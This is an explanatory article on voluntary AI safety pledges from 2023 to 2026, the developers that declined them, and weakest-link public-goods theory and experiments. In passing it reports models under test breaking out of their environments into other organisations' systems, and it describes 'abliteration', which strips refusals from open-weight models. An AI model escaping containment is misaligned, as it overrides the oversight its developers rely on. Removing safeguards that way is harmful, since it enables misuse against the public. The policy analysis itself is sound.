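# Voluntary AI safety commitments when some developers refuse to join

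## What are voluntary AI safety commitments, and which developers have stayed out?

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer to take precautions not required by law, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Usually a government brings the companies together and publishes the text. Five such pledges between 2023 and 2026 attracted most of the leading Western developers, but each of the first four lacked at least one important developer. A signatory is any company that has signed, whether or not it keeps its promise, while a holdout is one that could sign but doesn't, whether it refuses openly or stays silent. How much a holdout matters depends on the purpose of the pledge, which company is missing, and why.

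### How a pledge differs from a law

A pledge applies only to the companies that sign it, which often help write it, whereas a law applies to every company within its reach and a court or regulator can punish a breach. One example of a pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and President Trump called it "morally binding". In AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, but he also argued that companies cannot simply dismiss such codes, especially while calls for regulation are getting louder.

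Voluntary pledges sometimes precede laws and sometimes substitute for them. The Accord states that it may eventually make sense to codify its steps, which Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, interpret as leaving room for regulation. Duball described the Accord as a stopgap, with Congress at an impasse and Trump opposed to federal legislation. On 21 September 2026, eight days before the Accord, more than twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. AFP reported that the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and France did not sign that call.

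The two forms can also mix. In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary declaration of November 2026, the signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. This promise adds little when an authority has already made a standard compulsory, but it is what commits a company to a standard that the authority has only recognised.

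### Frontier developers and open-weight models

The pledges mostly address frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The frontier moves as models improve, so drafters have to define it. The White House commitments of July 2023 defined frontier models as those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Ee and O'Brien drew attention to this definition in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Read literally, it excluded every model already on the market, as well as any later model that only matched them.

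Developers also differ in how they release their models. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces. Many companies keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers, so customers can send requests and receive answers but never hold the model itself. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and change it. By 2023, Meta had released some of its most advanced models this way, while most of the other companies that signed that year's commitments were more reluctant to do so and sometimes cited the danger of misuse.

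The difference matters in practice for a safety pledge. A developer can add a filter to a model on its own servers, watch for abuse, or switch the model off, but it can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer.

### The five pledges

| Pledge | Companies that signed | Some that did not |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI (nine more later) | xAI; the Chinese developers |
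| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 21 May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI (later also 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia) | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Amazon, Microsoft; the Chinese developers |
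| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November 2026 | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; also Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia | Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI; the Chinese developers |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, among others | Unclear, since press reports name only some of the signatories |

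In 2023, the Biden administration secured the White House commitments from seven companies. Each promised to have people inside and outside the company attack its models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the priorities. The companies also promised to protect model weights from theft, including by insiders, to tell one another how malicious users got around safeguards, and to publish more about what their models could and could not do. They agreed to develop ways to identify AI-made images and audio. This was an early promise of content provenance, which is information showing where content came from and whether AI made it. The detailed commitments did not extend this promise to AI-written text.

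Ee and O'Brien found two gaps in how the text covered decisions to release a model. The signatories agreed to release weights "only when intended", but the text gave no guidance on when a company should intend to release them. It also didn't specify how a bad red-teaming result would affect a launch.

Eight more companies, including Nvidia and Cohere, joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Five days after the original announcement, four of the seven (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not founding members, but Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

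The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments at the AI summit there in 2024, with sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out the severe risks it will test for and the level at which it would consider each one intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those levels. This was more specific than anything in the 2023 text because it tied a test result to a decision, though each company still set its own thresholds.

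**The White House Accord (2026).** The Accord followed a run of incidents in which models under test broke out of their test environments and got into other organisations' systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as making industry self-regulation Washington's formal answer to those failures. The text runs to fewer than 400 words. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out as follows:

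1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developer intended) during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the companies should also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether someone has fixed the problems found.
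3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

More than thirty people attended the White House lunch, and six company leaders signed the accord. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were there, but neither company signed, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had proposed the idea and circulated a draft beforehand, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped to gather support. Zuckerberg described the result as "an accord that the whole industry could come to". Other signatories were less enthusiastic. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it a start, and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had in effect agreed to grade each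 other's homework.

The Accord contained no dates. Deadlines followed on 3 December 2026, after the six companies met the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board review is weaker, since each company will only "aim" to have its independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports these terms from the White House statement and notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the auditing deadline by hiring an auditor in December,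 even if no audit has begun.

LaCasse called the deadlines binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but added that the repercussions for missing them, if any, are unknown. On that evidence, "binding" means little more than that the companies agreed to the dates.

President Macron of France hosted the talks that produced the **Paris Call (2026)**, a declaration that both governments and companies signed. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise mechanisms to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments, researchers and developers together commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing the non-sensitive findings in a standard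 format, and to sharing information about serious incidents.

The official copies of the declaration differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies and six governments. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine companies, without the Japanese developer Sakana AI, and nine governments, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added. The Canadian notice described the list as open to new endorsements and still being updated, which would explain the extra governments but not the missing company. The Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include "verification" among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian copy does not contain the word. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) also gives the number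 of companies as ten, and names Google and Meta among those that did not sign. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign.

**The Dumfries House Principles (2026).** King Charles III convened AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The resulting text was discussed further in confidence before it was published on 4 December, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Its ten principles ask for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design and that stays under human control. They are much more general than the Accord's four layers. They are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), and LaCasse found it unclear how far they bind anyone.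 It is also unclear whether companies signed the principles or only helped develop them. The Straits Times said they were "developed with" Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others, while LaCasse, citing the BBC, referred to signatories.

### Where the Chinese developers stand

No Chinese company signed either White House pledge or the Paris Call. But Zhipu AI was one of the original sixteen signatories of the Seoul commitments, and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both publish model weights for download, did not.

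In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of safety commitments under China's AI Industry Alliance, a domestic trade body. The American companies have not signed these commitments, and China's developers remain largely outside the Western pledges.

### Who is outside a pledge, and why

A developer that stays out of one pledge may strongly support another, so the industry does not divide neatly into signers and holdouts. Anthropic and OpenAI signed all five pledges. Microsoft signed in 2023, in Seoul and in Paris, but did not sign the Accord. Meta drafted the Accord but did not sign in Paris. Amazon signed the first two pledges but neither the Accord nor the Paris Call. Meta's case alone is not enough to show that companies prefer pledges they helped write.

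Four different situations tend to go under the name of non-participation.

*The open refuser* has seen the text and turned it down. Holdouts seldom explain themselves, and the clearest reasons on record concern a European document rather than one of the five pledges. Meta declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainties for developers and went well beyond the underlying law. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, and called other parts harmful to innovation. The companies objected to the legal exposure and the other obligations in the package, not to safety as such. More often a company does not sign and gives no reason. AFP reported Microsoft's absence from the Accord without an explanation from the company, and an outsider cannot tell from silence whether the terms were too strict, too weak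 or badly timed.

Some developers stay out because nobody asked them to join, and they may have no objection to the commitments. The White House meetings of 2026 gathered the largest companies. After one in August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. A company can hardly adopt rules it is not allowed to read. An open list such as the Paris Call's largely removes this obstacle, because a small developer that knows of the declaration can ask to join. If it never does, it becomes a holdout in the ordinary sense.

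Developers that sign a commitment but do not comply with it are easy to overlook because they are on the list of signatories. Several companies that signed in Seoul, for instance, had not published the promised safety framework by the agreed date. When a signatory skips a precaution, the people whom the pledge should protect are no safer than if the company had never promised it.

*People who run downloaded models* are not asked to sign these commitments, which are written for developers. Once the weights of an open-weight model are public, anyone with suitable hardware can retrain the model or remove its safeguards. In the text drafted in Paris, developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique that edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They also agree that it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight models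 for researchers, but the text gives no method for doing so. The promise to build shutdown mechanisms covers only operations within the developers' control, which excludes all downloaded copies. Even if every developer in the world signed and complied, the pledge would not cover some uses of their models.

These cases call for different responses. An invitation may be enough for a firm that was never asked to join, and a firm that refused might join if the terms changed. If a signatory breaks its commitments, someone needs to monitor it. For models that anyone can download, a company's promise can make a difference only before it releases the weights.

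### Signatures and coverage

Coverage, the share of relevant activity that falls under a pledge, is a better measure of the pledge than the number of signatures, because developers differ so much in size and in what they make. That activity can be counted in models, users or risk. If ten of twelve chatbot companies sign, but the two that stay out serve 60% of users, the pledge includes 83% of the companies but covers 40% of users.

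Of the two main pledges of autumn 2026, the Paris Call has more signatories, with ten companies to the Accord's six. But the Paris signatories include Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters, and Hugging Face, best known as a site where others share their models. They don't include Google, Meta or xAI, which all train large general-purpose models and signed the Accord. The Accord therefore probably covers more of the most capable models. The comparison changes for someone worried about fake pictures, because Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators that people can download, signed the Paris Call but not the Accord.

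## When does one holdout undo everyone else's effort?

A pledge that covers 80% of the relevant activity might deliver 80% of the possible protection, all of it, or none. The result depends on how different developers' precautions combine. Economists first studied this question with dikes, city walls and military alliances in mind.

Much of the benefit of a safety precaution is a public good, meaning that everyone can enjoy it whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use does not reduce what is left for others. When a developer prevents a serious accident, it bears the cost alone, but its rivals and the public share the benefit. Companies may therefore invest too little in safety, especially against harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a market failure. Companies also have a reason to free ride, which means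 enjoying a public good while others pay for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a company that benefits when its competitors improve their security but would rather not pay to improve its own.

### The island of dikes

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island, Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. As Brooks retells the example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the whole island floods once the sea comes over the lowest dike, so an inhabitant who builds higher than the neighbours is no better protected. Flood protection on the island is a weakest-link good, meaning that its level equals the smallest contribution.

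The level of other goods depends on the sum of all contributions (summation goods) or on the largest single contribution (best-shot goods). Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three rules with the defence of a city. If the strength of the wall depends on the combined work of its builders, the sum matters. If the wall varies in height, the lowest point matters. If the city has several walls and only the highest counts, one good builder is enough.

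In a hypothetical group of five AI developers, each can contribute up to 8 units of some precaution. Four contribute 8 each and one contributes 0. Under the sum rule they produce 32 of a possible 40, so the holdout reduces everyone's protection by a fifth. Under the minimum rule they produce 0. Under the maximum rule they produce 8, the same as if the fifth developer had joined.

These numbers stand for precautions, so a holdout that takes the precaution without signing still contributes 8. For example, Microsoft's absence from the White House Accord lowers the minimum only if Microsoft also does less than the companies that signed.

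A threshold good appears only once enough parties contribute. A shared database of AI incidents might work this way, if it revealed patterns only after most developers had reported to it. Suppose the four willing developers supply 32 units. If the good needs 30, the holdout makes no difference. If it needs 35, the 32 units achieve nothing, and the holdout does as much damage as it would under the minimum rule. Some goods can follow both rules. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* studies such goods, and gives airline hijacking and contagious disease as cases where the outcome depends critically on the lowest contribution.

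### Between the sum and the minimum

Many safeguards fall somewhere between these rules. In a weaker-link good, low contributions count for more than high ones but do not settle the result alone. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, analyse a general formula for combining contributions. With a weight of 1/n on each of the n contributors, it becomes the power mean:

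X = ((1/n) Σ xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here X is the level of the good and xᵢ is the contribution of developer i. The formula raises each contribution to the power ρ (rho), averages the results, and then raises that average to the power 1/ρ. Suppose ρ = 0.5, four developers contribute 8 each, and the fifth contributes nothing. The square root of 8 is about 2.83, the average of four such values and a zero is 2.26, and squaring that gives 5.12. If all five had contributed 8, the result would have been 8, so the holdout reduces protection by 36%, compared with 20% under the sum rule.

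The parameter ρ measures how well one developer's effort can substitute for another's. At ρ = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, which is the sum rule divided by the number of developers. Lower values of ρ give more weight to low contributions and higher values give more weight to high ones, so the result approaches the minimum as ρ falls without limit and the maximum as it rises. In the table, four developers each contribute 8, and the fifth contributes either nothing or a token effort of 1.

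| ρ | Fifth developer contributes 0 | Fifth developer contributes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls without limit (minimum) | 0 | 1 |
| −5 | 0 | 1.38 |
| −1 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 5.12 | 6.07 |
| 1 (average) | 6.40 | 6.60 |
| 2 | 7.16 | 7.17 |
| Rises without limit (maximum) | 8 | 8 |

For any negative ρ, a single developer contributing zero makes the whole result zero. Cornes and Hartley define the formula this way to keep it continuous. But even a small effort from the holdout then raises the result substantially. At ρ = −1, one unit from the fifth developer raises it from 0 to 3.33, whereas under the average it adds only 0.2. For a weaker-link safeguard, it can be more useful to help a laggard take a first, modest precaution before asking the leaders to do more.

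The middle ground can also be described by weighting contributions by rank instead of using a power mean. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, ordered contributions from smallest to largest and gave each one a smaller weight than the one before. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, five full contributions produce 15.5 and one holdout cuts this to 7.5. One contributor in five therefore removes more than half the total, but the other four still produce something. Whether one refusal ruins a weaker-link good depends partly on the formula, and choosing a formula for a real safeguard takes judgement about how that safeguard fails.

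### Who has a reason to hold back

Free riding is most tempting when one party's effort can replace another's. In Varian's model, each party adds effort until the extra reliability from another unit is no longer worth the effort. Suppose one of five developers would stop once total effort reached 8, and the other four would stop at 6. Under the sum rule, the first developer contributes 8 and the others contribute nothing, because the total is already above the level at which they would stop. Total effort is then 8 out of a possible 40.

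Varian's result is extreme because the model assumes that every unit of effort costs the same. In the standard economic model, from which Cornes and Hartley start, people cut back when others give more, but by less than the others have added. If one party can commit first, it may choose to do nothing and leave the effort to the rest. Varian finds that total effort is never higher when parties decide in sequence than when they all decide at once, and is sometimes lower. A public refusal to join a pledge may therefore be a way of shifting the work to others, even for a developer that values the result.

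Under the maximum rule, one contributor is enough, and each party would prefer that someone else contribute. Cornes and Hartley give an example with two parties that each have an income of 8. Each party's score is the income it keeps multiplied by the level of the good. If one party spends 4 and the other spends nothing, the first scores 16 and the second scores 32. Both do better if the party that expects to pay instead gives 4 units of its income to the other. The recipient then has 12, spends 6 on the good, and scores 36, while the giver scores 24. For AI safety research, this is an argument for funding whichever team is best placed to make a discovery, even if it works for someone else.

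With a weakest-link good, a developer can't free ride, because cutting its contribution below the others' also cuts its own protection. Contributing more than the lowest of the others adds no protection, and Hirshleifer noted that neither of two parties would ever choose to contribute more than the other. Each developer does best by matching the lowest contribution among the others, up to the level it wants for itself.

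Brooks reproduces a small game in which each of two players can pay 1, and each receives 2 only if both pay. Each gains 1 if both pay, a player who pays alone loses 1, and both get 0 if neither pays. Neither player can gain from the other's payment without also paying, so the obstacle is doubt about whether the other will pay. A pledge can help even without a penalty, because a believable promise from one player gives the other a reason to pay.

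But matching works downwards too. Cornes and Hartley show that any common level of effort can be stable, from zero up to the level preferred by the party that wants least. If four developers want 8 and the fifth wants 3, all five may settle anywhere between 0 and 3. If the fifth wants 0, the only stable outcome is 0, because the other four have no reason to keep taking precautions that achieve nothing. In Varian's terms, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the system's reliability. Among AI developers, that might be a company with little reputation to lose, or one for which the precaution is unusually expensive.

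Willing parties may also settle for less than they all want. Hirshleifer expected them to reach the highest stable level, but experiments have not supported this, and Cornes and Hartley give a theoretical reason to doubt it. Under a strict minimum rule, the lowest contribution sets the common level. Cornes and Hartley study slightly softer rules and track the outcome as these approach the strict one. In their example, each party has an income of 16 and the best common level is 8, but five parties reach only 2.67 and ten reach 1.45. When everyone contributes equally under such a softer rule, an extra unit from one party raises the common level by only about 1/n of a unit, where n is the number of parties. Each party therefore has less reason to raise its contribution first as the group grows.

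A small chance of defection does similar harm. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) models computer owners whose security depends on the least protected member of their network. If each owner has a 1% chance of dropping out, the chance that at least one does is 5% among five owners and 63% among a hundred. Owners can also limit their own losses, for instance by keeping backups. Suppose an owner expects to lose 10 without any protection, full protection costs 4 and full backup costs 6. Protection is cheaper if everyone invests in it, but once the lowest level of protection in the network falls below two-thirds of full protection, everyone does better by abandoning it and paying for backups.

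The remedy for an unwilling party also depends on the rule. Under the sum rule, Varian finds that it is enough to fine the party that could have prevented the failure at the lowest cost. For a weakest-link good, a court needs a standard of due care, with liability for any party that falls below it. Willing parties can also use that standard to see which of the many possible levels to match. A voluntary pledge can set such a level too, but it carries no liability to make an unwilling developer meet it.

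With a threshold good, a developer's temptation to hold back depends on whether the others can reach the threshold without it. If the threshold is 30, each of the four willing developers knows that its withdrawal would leave 24 units, too few to produce any of the good. If the threshold is 20, three developers are enough, so each of the four can hope to be the one that drops out.

### Accidents and adversaries

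A holdout that skips a precaution is dangerous in any case, but how dangerous depends heavily on whether anyone seeks it out. Suppose first that accidents strike five developers by chance and independently, and that each year a careless developer has a 10% risk of a serious accident and a careful one has a 1% risk. The chance that all five get through the year safely is the product of their separate chances. If all five are careless, that is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of at least one accident. This risk falls to 13.5% if four are careful and to 4.9% if all five are.

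Partial uptake therefore achieves about three-quarters of the possible reduction in risk. The holdout accounts for most of the remaining risk but does not cancel what the others have done.

Those figures assume five developers of similar size. If the holdout runs far more systems than the rest, its risk of an accident might be 30% when careless and 3% when careful. The risk that at least one of the five has an accident is then 54% if all are careless, 33% if only the large one is, and 7% if none is. When only the large developer holds out, four of the five have taken the precaution, but they run much less than four-fifths of the systems and achieve less than half of the possible reduction in risk.

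One careless developer can undo the others' effort when an attacker knows which developer it is. Suppose the same percentages are how often a safeguard fails when someone asks a model for dangerous help. If four of the five developers are careful, a person who picks a model at random will succeed 2.8% of the time. An attacker who knows which developer is careless will use that developer's model and succeed 10% of the time, the same rate as if all five were careless.

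| Developers | At least one accident in a year | Safeguard fails, model picked at random | Safeguard fails, attacker picks the weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five careless | 41% | 10% | 10% |
| Four careful, one careless | 13.5% | 2.8% | 10% |
| Five careful | 4.9% | 1% | 1% |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise argues that strong security at one company gives limited protection if bad actors can exploit a competitor's vulnerable system. Displacement is the movement of users or activity from producers that apply a safeguard to producers that do not. Here, a small amount of displacement is enough to defeat the safeguard, because the few people who move are the ones it was meant to stop.

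The attacker also has an advantage that grows with the number of weak points. In the model in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a defender has to cover every weak point while the attacker concentrates on one. A defender with 40 units of resources and five weak points keeps out an attacker with 8 units half the time. With ten weak points, the same defender succeeds only a quarter of the time and needs 80 units to get back to half. Laboratory subjects broadly behave as this reasoning predicts. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* reports experiments in which attackers struck a single random target more than 80% of the time under one set of rules, but less than half the time under another. Five separate AI developers are in a worse position than the model's single defender, because the careful ones cannot move their spare resources to the careless one.

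Even so, an imperfect defence can sometimes stop an attacker. Varian also considers a contest in which each side weighs the burden of effort against what it stands to gain. If effort is less burdensome for the defender, relative to the stakes, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to keep deterring it. A safeguard at the weakest developer therefore does not have to be especially strong to stop people with modest aims and little patience. The weakest-producer calculation also assumes that the attacker knows which model is weakest, can get access to it, and finds it capable enough. If any of these assumptions is false, the four careful developers' efforts still do some good.

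*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that when many AI agents interact, the least secure component may limit the security of the whole system. If so, it argues, compliance by the major companies is not enough, and voluntary frameworks are unlikely to give adequate protection. That could be true of an agent that can read another company's messages, which might expose the whole network, but not of one that only gives its own customers bad advice.

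A holdout's effect also depends on whose safety is at stake. A partial pledge can serve its signatories well and do very little for the public. Grossklags and colleagues distinguish the weakest link from what they call the weakest target. A spammer who can use any computer to send messages will take over the least protected one and leave the others alone, so each owner wants to be slightly better protected than the worst. AI developers may be in a similar position when criminals choose among their models. If four companies are careful and a fifth is not, the four avoid the scandal and perhaps the lawsuits, but the victim is no better off because the criminal used the fifth company's model.

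Accidents can reverse this, so that careful companies suffer for a careless one's mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one AI developer's carelessness could devastate the entire industry, and predicts that companies will cut corners because most of the harm would fall on their competitors. If any serious accident turns the public against all five developers, each careful one faces the full 13.5% risk of that outcome, although its own systems account for only one percentage point. It would gain more from persuading the holdout to take care than from making its own systems even safer.

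### Why "AI safety" has no single rule

Sandler (2006) applied Hirshleifer's rules to defence, from burden sharing in alliances to the spread of weapons, and found that the choice of rule can lead to profoundly different policies. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues did something similar for AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025). They place jointly developing standards for safety assessment under the sum rule, which they call "aggregate efforts". Under the weakest link they place basic safety capabilities and monitoring, which every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI would need, much as disease surveillance has to reach every country where an outbreak could begin. Their best-shot examples, where one team's success could help everyone, are breakthroughs in making models robust or in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified.

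The mapping is a useful start, but its categories overlap. For standards, Blomquist and colleagues worry about "regulatory flight", in which developers move their work to places with lighter rules. When that can happen, the total effect is no longer the sum of each developer's contribution. Suppose five developers each have 20% of the activity and four of them adopt a standard, so that coverage is 80%. If half of the four developers' activity then moves to the fifth, coverage falls to 40%, although nobody has left the pledge. Their examples also concern countries more than companies, and a country with good monitoring may still be home to a developer that ignores it.

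A single measure can follow several rules, depending on the harm. For example, a filter might stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a poisonous gas. Someone who might mix household chemicals by mistake will probably ask whichever chatbot is already on their phone. Each developer that installs the filter protects its own share of these users, and the benefits add up, so a holdout removes only some of the protection. Someone who plans to poison others can look for a chatbot without the filter. The result is then close to the minimum, and one holdout may remove most of the protection. The research that produced the filter follows the maximum rule because every developer can use one team's published method, so a holdout has no effect on the discovery.

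The rule can also change as protection improves. Grossklags and colleagues describe two computers that exchange messages over a network. While either is poorly protected, an attacker targets the weaker one. Once both are secure, the attacker targets the routes between them instead. To cut the connection, the attacker must block every route, so one surviving route is enough to keep it open, making this a best-shot problem.

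For these reasons, no single rule fits all of AI safety. Blomquist and colleagues separate the safety of AI systems from the scientific knowledge behind them and the institutions that govern them, and also conclude that no single framing captures all of AI safety. They note that companies and states can keep some safety tools to themselves, and may want to when the same tools make models more capable. For example, an interpretability method, which helps researchers see how a model reaches its answers, is not a public good while its inventor keeps it secret.

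Brooks objects to the island example itself, because an owner who refuses to build a dike makes protection more expensive for the others but cannot prevent it. Suppose two owners each hold half of a square island, and one builds nothing. The other can still stay dry by building two stretches of dike along the coast and a third down the middle of the island, although on the usual account this owner should give up too. The third stretch makes the defense half as expensive again as the coastal dike alone. If both owners eventually defend themselves, they will have built five stretches between them when four would have been enough.

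Some people whom AI might harm can protect themselves in the same way. A hospital worried about wrong medical advice can buy its system from a careful developer, pay for extra tests and ignore the holdout's product. Someone whose face appears in a fake video can't protect themselves this way, because other people choose which generator to use.

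## How do people behave in experiments when the weakest contribution sets the result?

In laboratory games played for money where the lowest effort sets the result, pairs usually reach the highest effort without much trouble. Groups of six or more usually fall to the lowest effort available, or close to it, even though nobody gains by free riding and every member would earn more if they all chose the highest.

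Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared the sum, minimum and maximum rules. When players contributed in turn, their behaviour closely matched the theory, with the least free riding under the minimum rule and the most under the maximum rule. When they chose at the same time, their behaviour only partly matched it. Taking turns removes much of the doubt under the minimum rule because the second player can match the first. But these games had only two players. According to Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, the low free riding under the minimum rule holds up fairly well with three players but not with more.

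### The minimum-effort game

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tried the minimum rule on groups of 14 to 16 students. In each round every player picked a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort, without talking to the others. The experimenters then announced the lowest number and the next round began. Each player earned, in dollars:

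0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each unit of effort costs a member 10 cents. If everyone in the group adds one unit, each member gets 20 cents back. Each member earns $1.30 if all choose 7 units, but $0.70 if all choose 1.

Players' first choices varied widely. From the fourth round on, the lowest number chosen was 1 in all seven sessions, and by the tenth round 72% of the players were choosing 1.

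The players had understood the game. In *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) describes a further stage in which effort cost nothing. In that stage, 84% of players chose 7 immediately, and 96% were choosing it by the fifth round. The experimenters then restored the cost, and within five rounds 84% of players were choosing 1.

After this failure, some of the same students played in pairs for the same payoffs. With a fixed partner, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7. When partners changed every round, effort varied without a clear trend, so a small group was not enough by itself. It also seems to have mattered that partners could get used to each other.

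*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) pools the original results with those from several later versions of the game run by other researchers. The table shows how often the lowest effort in the fifth round was 7, 1 or something in between.

| Players in group | Number of groups | Lowest effort 7 | Lowest effort 2 to 6 | Lowest effort 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
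| 2 | 37 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The figures for the larger groups rest on few observations, but they are consistent. Some other experiments are exceptions. Cartwright and colleagues mention one in which players did a real task instead of picking a number, and effort was higher.

### How caution spreads

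The next table gives one player's earnings for three of the seven choices.

| Own effort | Lowest of the others is 7 | Lowest of the others is 4 | Lowest of the others is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | $0.70 | $0.70 | $0.70 |

A player who is sure that everyone else will choose 7 should also choose 7. But suppose a player thinks each of the others has a 90% chance of choosing 7 and will otherwise choose 1. In a pair, choosing 7 then earns $1.18 on average, well above the certain $0.70 from choosing 1. In a group of 15, the chance that all 14 others choose 7 is only 23%, so choosing 7 earns just $0.37 on average and the player should choose 1 instead.

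With one partner, choosing 7 is the better choice only if a player is at least 50% confident that the partner will also choose 7. In a group of five, the player needs to be at least 84% confident in each of the others, and in a group of 15, at least 95%.

The other players can do this arithmetic too. A player who would happily choose 7 has a reason to choose less if they suspect that someone else has doubts, and the others have to worry about that suspicion in turn. According to Crawford, to choose high, a player must think the high choice is obvious enough that everyone will believe it is obvious to everyone.

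Results then get worse as players gain experience. Once someone picks a low number, everyone who picked a higher one has wasted money and has a reason to go lower next time. Moving from 1 to 2 costs a player 10 cents and doesn't raise the minimum unless all the others move too. In a later experiment, *Do we all coordinate in the long run*, players above the minimum tended to drop to it regardless of the stakes or how long the game was due to last.

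Large groups fall to low choices mainly because the lowest choice sets the result. Van Huyck and colleagues also ran games in which earnings depended on the group's median choice, the one in the middle, so one cautious player could do little harm. Groups of nine settled within five or ten rounds on whatever median they had started with, and did not fall to the lowest choice.

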